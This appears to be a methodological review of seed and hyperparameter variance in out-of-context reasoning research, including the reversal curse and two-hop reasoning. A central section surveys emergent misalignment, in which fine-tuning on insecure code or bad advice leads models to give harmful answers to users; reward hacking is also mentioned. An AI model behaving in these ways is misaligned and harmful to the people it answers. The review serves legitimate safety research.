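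### What an error bar over questions leaves out

Many papers calculate their error bars from the number of test questions. If a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. This measures how much that model's score would vary with a new sample of questions, but leaves out the variation between training runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, a single run estimates the average score across runs with a standard error of √(1.6² + 10²), or 10.1 points. Using four times as many questions would only reduce this to 10.0.

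For OOCR, even 1.6 is too low when the questions are all about one latent. A model that has not connected City 50337 with Paris will get the country, the food and the river all wrong, so a thousand questions about one city are closer to one observation than to a thousand.

Jordan gives a way to tell real differences between models from noise due to a limited test. Suppose that whether a run gets one question wrong is unrelated to whether it gets another wrong. The variance of the score between runs would then be

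(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

where *n* is the number of questions and εᵢ is the share of runs that get question *i* wrong. Any variance beyond this comes from real differences in quality. Jordan trained 60,000 image classifiers to convergence at one setting and found a standard deviation of 0.149 points, almost exactly the 0.145 that the formula predicts. The lucky seeds were therefore hardly better than the others, and had mostly been lucky with the test images.

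But this result depended on test images that resembled the training images. When Jordan tested a second group of 1,000 classifiers on sketches instead of photographs, the real differences between runs had a standard deviation of 0.257 points, compared with 0.034 on the photographs. OOCR questions differ from the training data by design, so we should expect real differences between runs on them too.

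The seed can affect a large language model's results more than anything the researchers change on purpose. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used LoRA to train a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. The model wrote out its reasoning and was tested on ordinary mathematics, common sense and logic, so this is not OOCR. They trained the same configuration with three seeds. The seed set the starting values of the LoRA matrix A and the order of the data. The model always chose its most probable next word, so the evaluation involved no random sampling.

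| Seed | Mean score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The mean score fell from 76.2 to 68.7 when only the seed changed. The full range across seeds was 7.7 points, more than twice the 3.4-point sampling error the researchers report for a test of this size, and larger than the effect of any change they made to the data or the training recipe. The experiment invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. One recipe effect of 6.9 points survived because it held up across 15 separately trained models, so an effect smaller than the range between seeds can still be real.

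The model from seed 43 left out the requested final line in 41% of its answers, so it may not have been much worse at reasoning. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also report that changing the seed cut the share of true statements one model identified as true from 84.7% to 17.3%. They attribute the drop to the model answering "unknown" more often, not to a loss of ability. Similarly, a run in an OOCR experiment might learn the latent but no longer reliably answer in the expected form.

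### Scattered scores and split scores

Suppose a researcher trains three models to infer City 50337, and they score 90%, 5% and 5% on 100 OOCR questions for which the baseline is 5%. The mean is 33%. Another researcher's three models score 30%, 35% and 35%, which also gives a mean of 33%. In the second experiment, every model has learned something, and a fourth would probably also score about 33%. In the first, one model inferred the city and the other two scored at baseline, so there is no reason to think that a fourth would score near the mean.

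The mean of 33% combines how often runs succeed with how well the successful ones do. A change of setting could raise it by making success more frequent or by improving the runs that already succeed, and these need different explanations. The median, 5%, does not reflect the successful run at all. The usual 95% confidence interval for the mean is no more helpful, because with three runs it extends from −89% to 155%, which includes impossible values. Jordan's formula also shows the problem, since independent errors on 100 questions would produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points between runs, but the observed value is 49.

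Listing every score and giving the success rate across runs is more informative. If the threshold for success is 50%, one of the three runs succeeds, but the 95% interval for the true success rate extends from about 1% to 91%. Three runs are therefore enough to show that some succeed and others fail, but too few to measure how often runs succeed.

Splits like this also occur in other kinds of training. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained image models to judge whether two objects are the same, then tested them on unfamiliar kinds of objects. They trained five models at each setting and reported medians. Their best type of model had median accuracies above 95% on all the unfamiliar kinds, but one of its five runs did much worse, as did two of five for the second-best type. A footnote mentions these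 weaker runs, which the medians do not show.

In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), small transformers had to work out parts of a rule whose outputs were missing from the training data, and each run either fully succeeded or fully failed. The proposed explanation is that until a model predicts the visible outputs well (roughly 85% accuracy), its mistakes about the hidden ones don't cause detectable errors elsewhere, so training can't correct them. Similarly, a model learning about City 50337 may need fairly good distance estimates before identifying the city improves them further. Runs that reached that point before training ended would succeed and the rest would fail. This is speculation, but training the failed runs for longer could test it.

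Some disagreements between runs come from the scoring. Suppose one run gives Paris a probability of 55% and London 45%, and another run gives the reverse. If the researcher scores only the most probable answer, the first run gets 100% and the second gets 0%, although the two models are very similar. Reporting the probabilities would show that similarity. Trying several thresholds for success also helps. When Ootani varied the threshold from 60% to 80%, the number of seeds whose outcome changed with the number of threads ranged from 45 to 62 out of 300, so that finding does not depend on the choice of 70%.

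### What studies of OOCR and its relatives have found

Krasheninnikov and colleagues provide the best-replicated result close to OOCR. They used 20 seeds for the main experiment, 30 for a version about books, films and other creative works, and 50 for a toy version with a small model trained from scratch. In the main experiment, most of the 95% confidence intervals were too narrow to see on the graphs, which is good evidence that the runs didn't split into high-scoring and low-scoring groups. If a third of the 20 runs had scored 90% and the rest 5%, the interval would have extended about 19 points either side of the mean.

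With this many runs they could also detect weak effects. When they moved the tag to the end of each definition, the models still absorbed new definitions more readily if they had the reliable tag, with a *p*-value of 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ on questions like those in training. The effect was not statistically significant on more direct questions about who an alias stood for. A study with two or three runs could easily have missed the effect on the training-style questions, or mistaken noise for an effect on the direct ones.

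The runs in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments may agree so well because each one contains many facts. The main dataset covers 4,000 people, so each group compared in the second stage has about 320 aliases. If a model learns a random subset of the aliases, different runs will learn different ones and still get nearly the same average. A run with a single hidden city has no such averaging, so the close agreement in these experiments is weak evidence that runs on the city task would agree.

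Their batch-size results came from fewer runs. In Pythia-2.8B, the effect shrank with larger batches. A second test, on Pythia-1B, used five seeds for each batch size. Larger batches again tended to give a weaker effect, but the trend seemed to reverse at the smallest batch size, 32, and with five seeds it is hard to know whether the reversal is real. The spread between runs at one batch size also may not apply at another, because when one batch holds almost the whole dataset, there is hardly any data order left to vary.

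In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) trained small transformers on invented facts and on questions that combine two facts, leaving out, for instance, every combined question that involves somebody's mother. When the models had to answer directly, as OOCR requires, every run failed on every kind of missing element. When the models wrote out the intermediate step, some runs generalised to the missing elements and others did not, with no clear pattern. Writing out the step is not OOCR, so this disagreement is not evidence that OOCR depends on the seed. Johnston and colleagues suggest only that the seed may be responsible for the disagreement, since there were few runs and they also differed in model size and dataset size.

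Runs can also reach the same score in different ways. Wang and colleagues trained a steering vector for the same hidden function five times with different seeds. The five vectors served the same purpose but had low cosine similarity with one another.

Part of the difference could be left over from the start of training. Each vector began as a random direction with length 1, and the researchers did not use weight decay, which would have gradually removed the parts that do nothing. Suppose that every run adds the same useful vector, of length *L*, to its own random start. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the cosine similarity between two finished vectors would be about

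L² / (L² + 1)

This is 0.2 if *L* is 0.5, but 0.9 if *L* is 3. So the random starts explain a low similarity only if training moved the vectors by less than their initial length. If training moved them further and the similarity is still low, the runs must have found different directions that work. In that case, a researcher who analyses the vector from one run is studying one of many solutions, and the others may behave differently on untested questions.

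### How settings and seeds interact

The success rate depends on the training settings, so it is incomplete when reported without them. Ootani varied weight decay, with ten seeds at each value. With no weight decay, 20% of runs learned to add unseen numbers, compared with 90% at a weight decay of 0.1 and none at 1.0.

If researchers sweep the learning rate with one run at each value, chance alone can make it look as if only some rates work. Suppose they try five learning rates, and a third of runs succeed at every rate. There is still an 86% chance that the five runs will include both successes and failures. The researchers would probably see OOCR at one or two rates and not at the others, and could easily conclude that it needs a carefully chosen rate.

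Ootani describes nearly making this kind of mistake. In early results, training on a GPU instead of a CPU seemed to cut the success rate from 95% to 45%. When Ootani ran the same 100 seeds on both, 86 succeeded on the CPU and 85 on the GPU, though 19 seeds succeeded on only one of the two.

Running more seeds at the same setting doesn't show whether a failure comes from the setting or from a limit on the model's ability. On a harder arithmetic task, Ootani's model failed with all ten seeds when it trained on about 8% of the possible examples, but succeeded with all five seeds tried when it trained on 40%.

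Disagreement between runs can also be a clue about the learning rate. Jordan found that the best learning rate for one kind of image classifier also gave the least variation in score. Doubling that rate increased the real variance between runs an estimated fivefold, although the standard deviation of the observed scores rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points. Jordan conjectures that the best rate is generally the highest one at which runs don't differ in real quality. If this is true of OOCR, split outcomes may mean that the learning rate is slightly too high, and the next step would be to try a lower rate before adding more seeds.

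### Whether a lucky seed shows a capability

Suppose only one of 20 runs produces a model that identifies City 50337 as Paris, and that model correctly answers 90 of 100 five-option questions about the city.

One could argue that a single run with 90 out of 100 correct answers proves the capability, because guessing at each question would not produce that score and the model came from ordinary training on the documents. A rate of one run in 20 is also quite high for the safety concern about deleted facts. Many people may fine-tune the same open model, and anyone who wants the capability can train 20 models and keep the best.

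Differences between seeds can also have a cause inside the model. Yang and Park trained two pretrained models that generalised badly to imitate the internal activations of one that generalised well. After fine-tuning, their accuracy on the mixed test reached 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to imitate the better model's outputs instead left accuracy at about 0.07. So, at least in these small models, the better seed had produced something useful inside the model that the others lacked but could learn.

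The correct answers could have been an accident, because all 100 questions depend on a single belief about which city City 50337 is. Suppose the models learned only that it is large and famous, and each settled arbitrarily on one of 20 such cities. About one run in 20 would then name Paris and answer nearly every question correctly without having inferred the location. The other runs would be just as confident in cities such as Tokyo or London. This is plausible, because GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul, which is larger and better known, when the hidden city was Ankara.

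When the scores differ by less, picking the best run inflates the score, just as picking the best layer does. Retesting that run on new questions usually reveals the inflation. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each. For the smaller model, the 15% of runs that scored best on one set of questions were only 0.09 points better than average on another set. For the larger model, whose fine-tuning is known to be unstable, most of the variation reflected real differences in quality between runs.

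If one run identifies City 50337 as Paris and others fail, the researcher has to look at the failed runs' answers to judge whether the successful run inferred the city or guessed it. If the failed runs named other French cities, or Brussels, they had probably learned roughly where the city was, and the successful run looks like the best case of a real ability. If they named famous cities all over the world, the successful run's answer looks like a guess. Asking the successful model new questions about Paris would not settle the matter, because a model that had guessed Paris would pass them too. Reusing the successful seed with a different hidden city would not help either, since new data makes it a different run.

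Hiding several cities in each run from the start is better. A model that picks arbitrarily among 20 famous cities would name five hidden cities correctly about once in three million runs. One model that names all five is therefore strong evidence that inference is possible, even if the other 19 models fail, whereas one model that names a single hidden city is weak evidence.

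## Emergent misalignment as a test of robustness

Few groups have repeated the experiments on inductive OOCR, but many have repeated a related one under different settings. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves or called for the eradication of humanity. Other groups have since produced the effect by fine-tuning on bad medical, financial and sports advice.

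### How close it comes to out-of-context reasoning

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) counts emergent misalignment as out-of-context reasoning because the model seems to connect separate things it learned in training. No training document states that whoever wrote the code is malicious, but malice would explain why the code is insecure, just as City 50337 being Paris explains its distances from other cities. A model that inferred malice might then answer other kinds of question maliciously, even with no code in the prompt.

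Emergent misalignment is only partly like inferring a city from distances. Enough distances identify one city, but insecure code could come from a careless programmer just as well as a malicious one. There is also no correct reply to a remark such as "I feel bored", so researchers can't compute an OOCR score. Instead, they ask another language model to judge each answer and report the share that is coherent but misaligned. A model could have a high misalignment rate without inferring anything, if fine-tuning simply weakened the effects of its safety training.

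*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) tested whether lost safety training explains emergent misalignment by comparing the internal activations of Qwen2.5-32B before and after fine-tuning. All fine-tuned versions of the chat model shifted back towards the pretrained model in much the same way, whether they were trained on secure or insecure code. Only the versions trained on insecure code with LoRA also shifted towards a direction associated with misaligned answers, and only those versions gave such answers at more than a negligible rate. Lost safety training is therefore not enough to explain emergent misalignment in these models.

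Generalization from bad advice is less like OOCR than generalization from insecure code is. If a model trained to give harmful medical advice also gives harmful financial advice, it may just be carrying over a habit. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models on combinations of three subjects and four tasks, such as giving advice and summarising. Misalignment spread more strongly to new subjects with the same task than to new tasks on the same subject, as one would expect of a habit.

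Terry looked for a similar kind of generalisation and did not find it. Terry fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to like sports teams from the American South and another to like teams from coastal states, expecting the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both copies' political answers changed, but in similar ways and with no clear lean. Terry trained each copy for four epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, and notes that other settings might have produced a clearer pattern.

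### Rank and fine-tuning method

Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They found emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, higher-rank adapters, and full fine-tuning of models of up to 14 billion parameters. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used the same three kinds of advice and found misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time on 168 prompts about other subjects. Drake and Eberstadt extended the full fine-tuning result to 32 billion parameters. At that size, 22% of answers were misaligned after training on bad medical advice, compared with 1% after training on good advice.

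With insecure code, the fine-tuning method matters much more. In the same 32-billion-parameter chat model, Drake and Eberstadt found 3.4% misaligned answers after LoRA at rank 32 and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. The rate after full fine-tuning stayed near zero with all four seeds they checked. When they varied the LoRA rank, the rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Their two figures for rank 32 differ by almost two points, so small differences between ranks may be noise, but the overall decline is large.

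They suggest that a rank-1 adapter is too small to learn the security flaws as a separate skill, so training instead strengthens the model's existing tendency to misbehave, which helps a little with writing bad code. A larger adapter can learn the flaws directly. This would explain why the method matters for code, but not why the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models never exceeded about 2% at any rank.

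An unsuitable learning rate could also explain the near-zero result for full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt tried rates of 1, 2 and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for one to three epochs. At most 1.6% of coherent prose answers were misaligned, and that maximum occurred at the lowest rate. Their LoRA runs used 10⁻⁵. LoRA usually uses a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, so the matching rate for full fine-tuning would be 10⁻⁶, which is below the range they tried. Full fine-tuning might produce somewhat more misalignment at that rate, but it would have to produce far more to match the rank-1 adapter, which reached 15.8% on the same measure.

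### Learning rate and length of training

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. The effect reappeared in GPT-4o, but 7.5% of answers to the original eight questions were misaligned, compared with roughly 20% in the original study. Differences in the training run, OpenAI's service or the judge could have contributed to the gap.

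They trained the open models with rank-32 LoRA for 43 steps, using two seeds for nearly all of them. For each seed, they trained one copy of the model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared the copies' alignment scores on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the insecure-code copy scored for the five models with a significant drop on at least one seed.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
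|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 (*p* < 0.001) | 4.42 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 (*p* < 0.001) | 1.21 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (*p* = 0.051) | 2.06 (*p* < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (*p* = 0.205) | 2.29 (*p* = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (*p* = 0.192) | 1.00 (*p* < 0.001) |

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that only two of the 12 models show the effect consistently. That is a little too harsh. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base lost 1.34 points on its first seed, which counts as a failure to show the effect, while Qwen3-235B lost 1.02, which counts as a success because its scores were less noisy. The three inconsistent models' runs differ more in whether the effect is statistically significant than in whether it appears. Still, the other seven models showed little or no sign of it.

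Misalignment also appeared late. By step 8, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task, but its misalignment did not yet differ significantly from that of the copy trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs with a significant effect, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. However, Schreiber and Goldstein chose the latest checkpoint without a significant difference as the stopping point, and a small effect can easily miss significance at one checkpoint by chance. Misalignment may therefore have started somewhat before the checkpoint they chose.

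For GPT-4o, they could not save checkpoints, so they tried a learning rate of 0.03 times the default. This removed 76.5% of the alignment loss and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Although they tested only one such rate, the result is direct evidence that a low rate can remove most of the broader misalignment with little loss of performance on the training task.

Misalignment may start late only with insecure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, and none had a safe checkpoint that kept 90% of its progress. On average, the last safe checkpoint came after 39% of the progress. These figures are not directly comparable with those for insecure code, because Schreiber and Goldstein measured progress by training loss for medical advice and by how secure the model's code was for insecure code. A code security score can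 reach its limit while the loss is still falling, which would make misalignment seem to start later.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a similar link between learning and misalignment in other models and datasets. In most cases, misalignment rose as the training loss fell. They also trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including ones that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. No schedule produced a model that learned the advice as well as the others did but was substantially less misaligned. When models are trained on bad advice, then, the training settings seem to affect misalignment mainly by changing how much the model learns.

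### Whether misalignment appears suddenly

Turner and colleagues also reported a sudden transition during training. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), a rank-1 adapter learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of steps. The paper also describes a study by Arnold and Lörch (2025) in which behaviour changed well after a peak in the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient). If such a peak reliably came before misalignment, a developer could use it as a warning.

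Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for these signs in Qwen2.5-14B, which they trained on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They reproduced emergent misalignment with both a single rank-1 adapter and rank-32 adapters throughout the model. But they saw no matching spike in the gradient norm, only one near step 200 that they consider spurious.

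This is weaker evidence against Turner and colleagues than it first appears. The gradient norms that Rao and colleagues published come from the rank-32 model, but the transition they were trying to reproduce occurred at rank 1. For the rank-1 model, they measured how sharply the adapter's path through training turned, by comparing its positions five steps before and after each point. The path turned suddenly near step 200 of the first risky phase, but did nothing similar in later phases. They found no link between the turn and misalignment, but the misalignment curve they cite is from the rank-32 model.

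So their results give good reason to doubt that a gradient spike is a general warning sign, but they don't rule out the transition under Turner and colleagues' settings. They also can't isolate the effect of rank, because the rank-1 adapter had a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and α = 256, while the rank-32 adapters had 10⁻⁵ and α = 64 and covered many more weights. Both setups produced emergent misalignment, so it doesn't require one particular setup, but this doesn't show which produces more of it.

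### Realignment and the length of answers

The other main result from Rao and colleagues concerns the data. At first, misaligned models seemed to recover after only 40 examples of safe advice, and then stayed aligned even when training on risky advice resumed. One could easily have concluded that misalignment is shallow and that a little safe data gives lasting protection.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign a recovered model again. The first result had depended on a difference in length that was unrelated to safety. Changing the learning rate or adding seeds would probably not have revealed this, because every run would have used the same mismatched answers.

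Answer length can also affect the amount of training, because a longer answer gives the model more tokens to learn from. 40 long safe answers may therefore have more effect than 40 short ones. This may be part of the explanation, but Rao and colleagues did not separate it from other effects of length.

Askin and colleagues found that training on safe data from almost any of their 12 combinations of subject and task reduced misalignment to nearly zero. This is consistent with the length result, because they measured whether models had recovered by the end of that training, while Rao and colleagues' correction mostly concerned how quickly models recover and whether the recovery lasts.

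The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the test questions. In Schreiber and Goldstein's GPT-4o experiment, fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the alignment score by 32 percentage points when they asked the model for its one wish, but by only 2 points when a user complained about their husband. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on 13 datasets and found that models with the same overall rate could misbehave in different ways. Two studies that use different questions can therefore report different rates even if their models are equally misaligned.

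### How tuning gets mixed up with model size

Larger models seem more prone to emergent misalignment in some studies. Across GPT-4o and the 12 open models, Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and the effect of insecure code, and a stronger one for medical advice. But they used rules of thumb to set each open model's learning rate separately, and their GPT-4o result shows that the learning rate can greatly change the effect. If the rules gave the largest models learning rates that were high for their size, some of the apparent effect of size would be due to the learning rate.

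Domingues and colleagues instead trained all eight of their models for one epoch, with a single learning rate and a single seed. This has the same drawback as the shared settings for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Connecting the Dots*.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) shows how hard it can be to separate the two influences. Africa and Mani first fine-tuned models to misbehave in one of four ways, including emergent misalignment and reward hacking. They then trained the models further on their own outputs, using methods meant to make their answers more consistent, and measured whether the bad behaviour grew or shrank. The settings for the first stage depended on the behaviour and model size, and the paper gives two conflicting versions of them. These are the settings for emergent misalignment.

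| | 7 to 20 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 5 | 1 |
| Description of the models | 2 epochs at 10⁻⁵ | 7 epochs at 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Table of settings | 3 epochs at 10⁻⁴ | 20 epochs at 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The larger models trained for more epochs in both versions. If the datasets and batch sizes were the same, the larger models' weights could have moved about 2 to 18 times as far as the smaller models' in the first version, and about three times as far in the second. The smaller models' learning rate differs tenfold between the versions, so anyone repeating the experiment from the paper would need to check the code.

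At 70 billion parameters, consistency training eliminated emergent misalignment but increased reward hacking, which it had usually reduced in smaller models. Africa and Mani call these results exploratory and suggest, among other things, that larger models may carry out bad strategies more coherently. But the larger models were also trained on reward hacking for at least twice as many epochs, which could have made it harder to remove. The results could also be due to chance, since there was only one seed. The 40 runs at this size do little to rule this out, because each behaviour has only two starting models, each used with five methods.

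They also excluded runs in which the first stage failed to produce misalignment. This makes sense for their purpose, since there is no misalignment to remove from a model that never misbehaved. But the remaining runs can't show how reliably fine-tuning produces the effect, or whether its reliability depends on model size. To learn that, researchers would need to report the failures and try several learning rates and training lengths at each size.

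### Which parts hold across settings

The emergent misalignment result most robust to changes in settings is that training on harmful advice leads to harmful behaviour more broadly. Different groups have found this with LoRA ranks from 1 upwards, with full fine-tuning, and in models from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. The amount of harmful behaviour varies with how much the model has learned and which questions it is asked.

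Training on insecure code does cause emergent misalignment, but much less reliably. The effect can nearly vanish with a higher LoRA rank, full fine-tuning, a lower learning rate or earlier stopping, and many open models hardly show it at all. The evidence for a sudden transition is even weaker, and realignment looked easy partly because of answer length.

Fine-tuning on insecure code also resembles inductive OOCR more closely than fine-tuning on bad advice does, because the model has to generalise from flawed programs to broader malice. Bad advice already contains the kind of harmful behaviour that appears in the tests. The many successful replications with bad advice are therefore weak evidence that inductive OOCR would be equally robust, and the results with insecure code suggest that it might not be.

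## What a positive result and a negative result each show

Most of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code showed little or no emergent misalignment. This doesn't cast doubt on whether the effect exists, because other models clearly showed it. If no model had shown it, the result would have been much harder to interpret. How much an experiment proves depends on which claim it is meant to support: that out-of-context reasoning can occur, that it occurs reliably, that it is stronger in one model or method than in another, or that it does not occur.

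### What each claim assumes about untested settings

Let S(*m*, *s*) be the average OOCR score of model *m* over many runs at setting *s*, and let *b* be the baseline.

| Claim | What has to be true | What an untested setting could do |
|---|---|---|
| OOCR can occur | S(*m*, *s*) > *b* for at least one *s* | Nothing |
| It occurs reliably | Nearly every run beats *b* at every *s* in a stated range | Produce failures inside the range |
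| It is stronger in A than in B | The highest S(A, *s*) exceeds the highest S(B, *s*) | Raise B's best score above A's |
| It does not occur | S(*m*, *s*) ≤ *b* for every *s* | Refute the claim with one success |

To show that OOCR can occur, a researcher needs one model that beats the baseline by more than chance, and good reason to think that it did so by using the latent or the learned fact rather than a shortcut. One possible shortcut is for the model to write out its reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested newer models on real facts through an outside service. It acknowledges a small chance that the scores for Gemini models are much too high, because the models may sometimes have written out reasoning that the service did not pass on.

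Calling an effect reliable requires a high success rate, runs that vary in the ways other people's runs would, and a stated range of settings. Ten successes at one learning rate show only that the effect is reliable at that rate.

The best score observed for a model is only a lower bound on what it can do. To conclude that model A is better than model B, a researcher needs an upper bound for B as well as a lower bound for A, and the runs don't provide the upper bound. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 in *Connecting the Dots* is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

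Showing that a model can't make some inference requires an upper bound on its performance at every setting, which more seeds at one setting can't supply. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the model can make the inference, and that if it can, any one setting has a 10% chance of working. Failure at one setting, even with a thousand seeds, lowers the 50% only to 0.45/0.95, or 47%. Failure in a sweep that had an 80% chance of finding a working setting, if one exists, would lower it to 0.1/0.6, or 17%.

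### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tried hard to eliminate the effect they had named. They fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", then asked who directed it. Thirty facts gave the name first, 30 others gave the description first, and a further 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to teach the models that facts can be reversed. Each fact had 30 wordings per order.

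The largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description, which is harder to reproduce word for word, 50.0% of the time when the question followed the training order. When the question reversed that order, the model scored 0.0% on names and 0.1% on descriptions.

The sweeps covered these facts and a second task, in which the model learned instructions, for example to answer "Charlotte's Web" when asked about its favourite childhood book.

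| Task | Models | Learning rates | Batch sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented celebrities | GPT-3 350M | Multipliers of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
| Invented celebrities | Llama 7B | 10⁻⁶, 2 × 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1, 4, 16 |
| Instructions | Llama 7B, 13B and 30B | 10⁻⁶, 2 × 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 8, 32, 128 |

On the celebrity task, reverse accuracy was near zero at every setting. The researchers then used the best GPT-3 setting, a learning-rate multiplier of 0.2 with batches of 16, to train three seeds at each of four model sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The model did not give the correct name a significantly higher probability than a random name in any of these 12 runs. The correct name was slightly less probable in 11 of them, so the results show no sign of a weak effect that more seeds would have revealed.

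On the instruction task, each size of Llama was trained for 20 epochs with five seeds at its best setting. Accuracy was above 80% when the instruction gave the question first and below 7% when it gave the answer first. The paper attributes the few correct answers in the answer-first case to chance.

These sweeps make it very unlikely that the failure comes from an unlucky learning rate or batch size. The GPT-3 sweep ran for ten epochs and varied the learning-rate multiplier by a factor of 8 and the batch size by a factor of 16, so the limit on how far a weight can move varies by a factor of 128. Neighbouring multipliers are a factor of two apart, so any working range between 0.05 and 0.4 that spans more than a factor of two would have shown up.

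The Llama sweep has a larger gap in learning rates, between 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, which includes OLMo's best rate in the experiments by Feng and colleagues (3 × 10⁻⁶). Berglund and colleagues plotted accuracy in the training order for the GPT-3 sweep but not for the Llama sweep, so readers can't tell which Llama settings taught the facts properly.

The researchers varied other things less thoroughly. One GPT-3 run on a larger dataset of 40,000 documents failed in the same way. Ten runs of prompt tuning also failed, though these runs taught only one fact. Prompt tuning trains a few vectors placed before the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The researchers did not try LoRA. They concede that a negative is hard to prove, because they could always have missed a setting that works.

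Changing the training data eventually produced a success. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) paired names at random to form 100 couples and trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to name each wife's husband. Trained on these facts alone, the model never learned to name the wives. The researchers then added sentences that contain no new facts, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", and repeated each original fact six times. Accuracy at naming the wives rose to about 50%, with three seeds.

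The result also depended on weight decay. Mean accuracy was 12% at a weight decay of 0.15, 50% at 0.20, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. A researcher who tried the right data with a weight decay of 0.15 might well have given up on it.

So the broad claim that a model can't reverse a fact unless it has seen the reverse order is false. The narrower finding, that training on "A is B" alone doesn't teach a model that B is A, still holds, and Ma and colleagues reproduced it. An earlier paper, *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024), greatly improved reversal by training models on text in both directions, keeping names intact. That result isn't evidence against even the broad claim, because the models had seen the reverse order.

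### Two facts learned separately

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* reports a failure and a success from experiments with very different settings. Balesni, Korbak and Evans invented 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" (a city). The two facts were always in separate documents, and each fact had 30 wordings. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with both a direct answer and a step-by-step one, to encourage the model to learn how to combine facts. The test used combined questions about the other 243 chains.

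Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all did well when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer directly. The researchers used three seeds for Llama. For Llama and Qwen, they also compared the loss on the correct answers with the loss on shuffled ones, and found almost no difference at any point in training. This means these two models gave the right city almost no more probability than a wrong one.

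The researchers then tried two changes to Llama's training, neither of which worked. One was to train the first fact into earlier layers than the second, so that the model could look them up in the right order. The other was to add a term to the loss that rewarded the model for representing the spouse partway through its computation.

The success came when Llama had already learned one of the two facts in pretraining. For instance, the researchers taught it that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked about the creator of her favourite language. Across 17 such datasets, with three seeds each, Llama correctly answered about 20% of the questions that combined the two facts without writing out any reasoning. It recalled the new facts over 99% of the time and the old ones about 65% of the time.

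This success refutes the general claim that language models can't combine two separately learned facts without writing out the steps, but it does not refute the narrower claim about two fine-tuned facts. If the general claim had been true, reading a model's written reasoning would have been a much more dependable safeguard, so accepting the claim on the evidence of the first experiment could have been a serious mistake.

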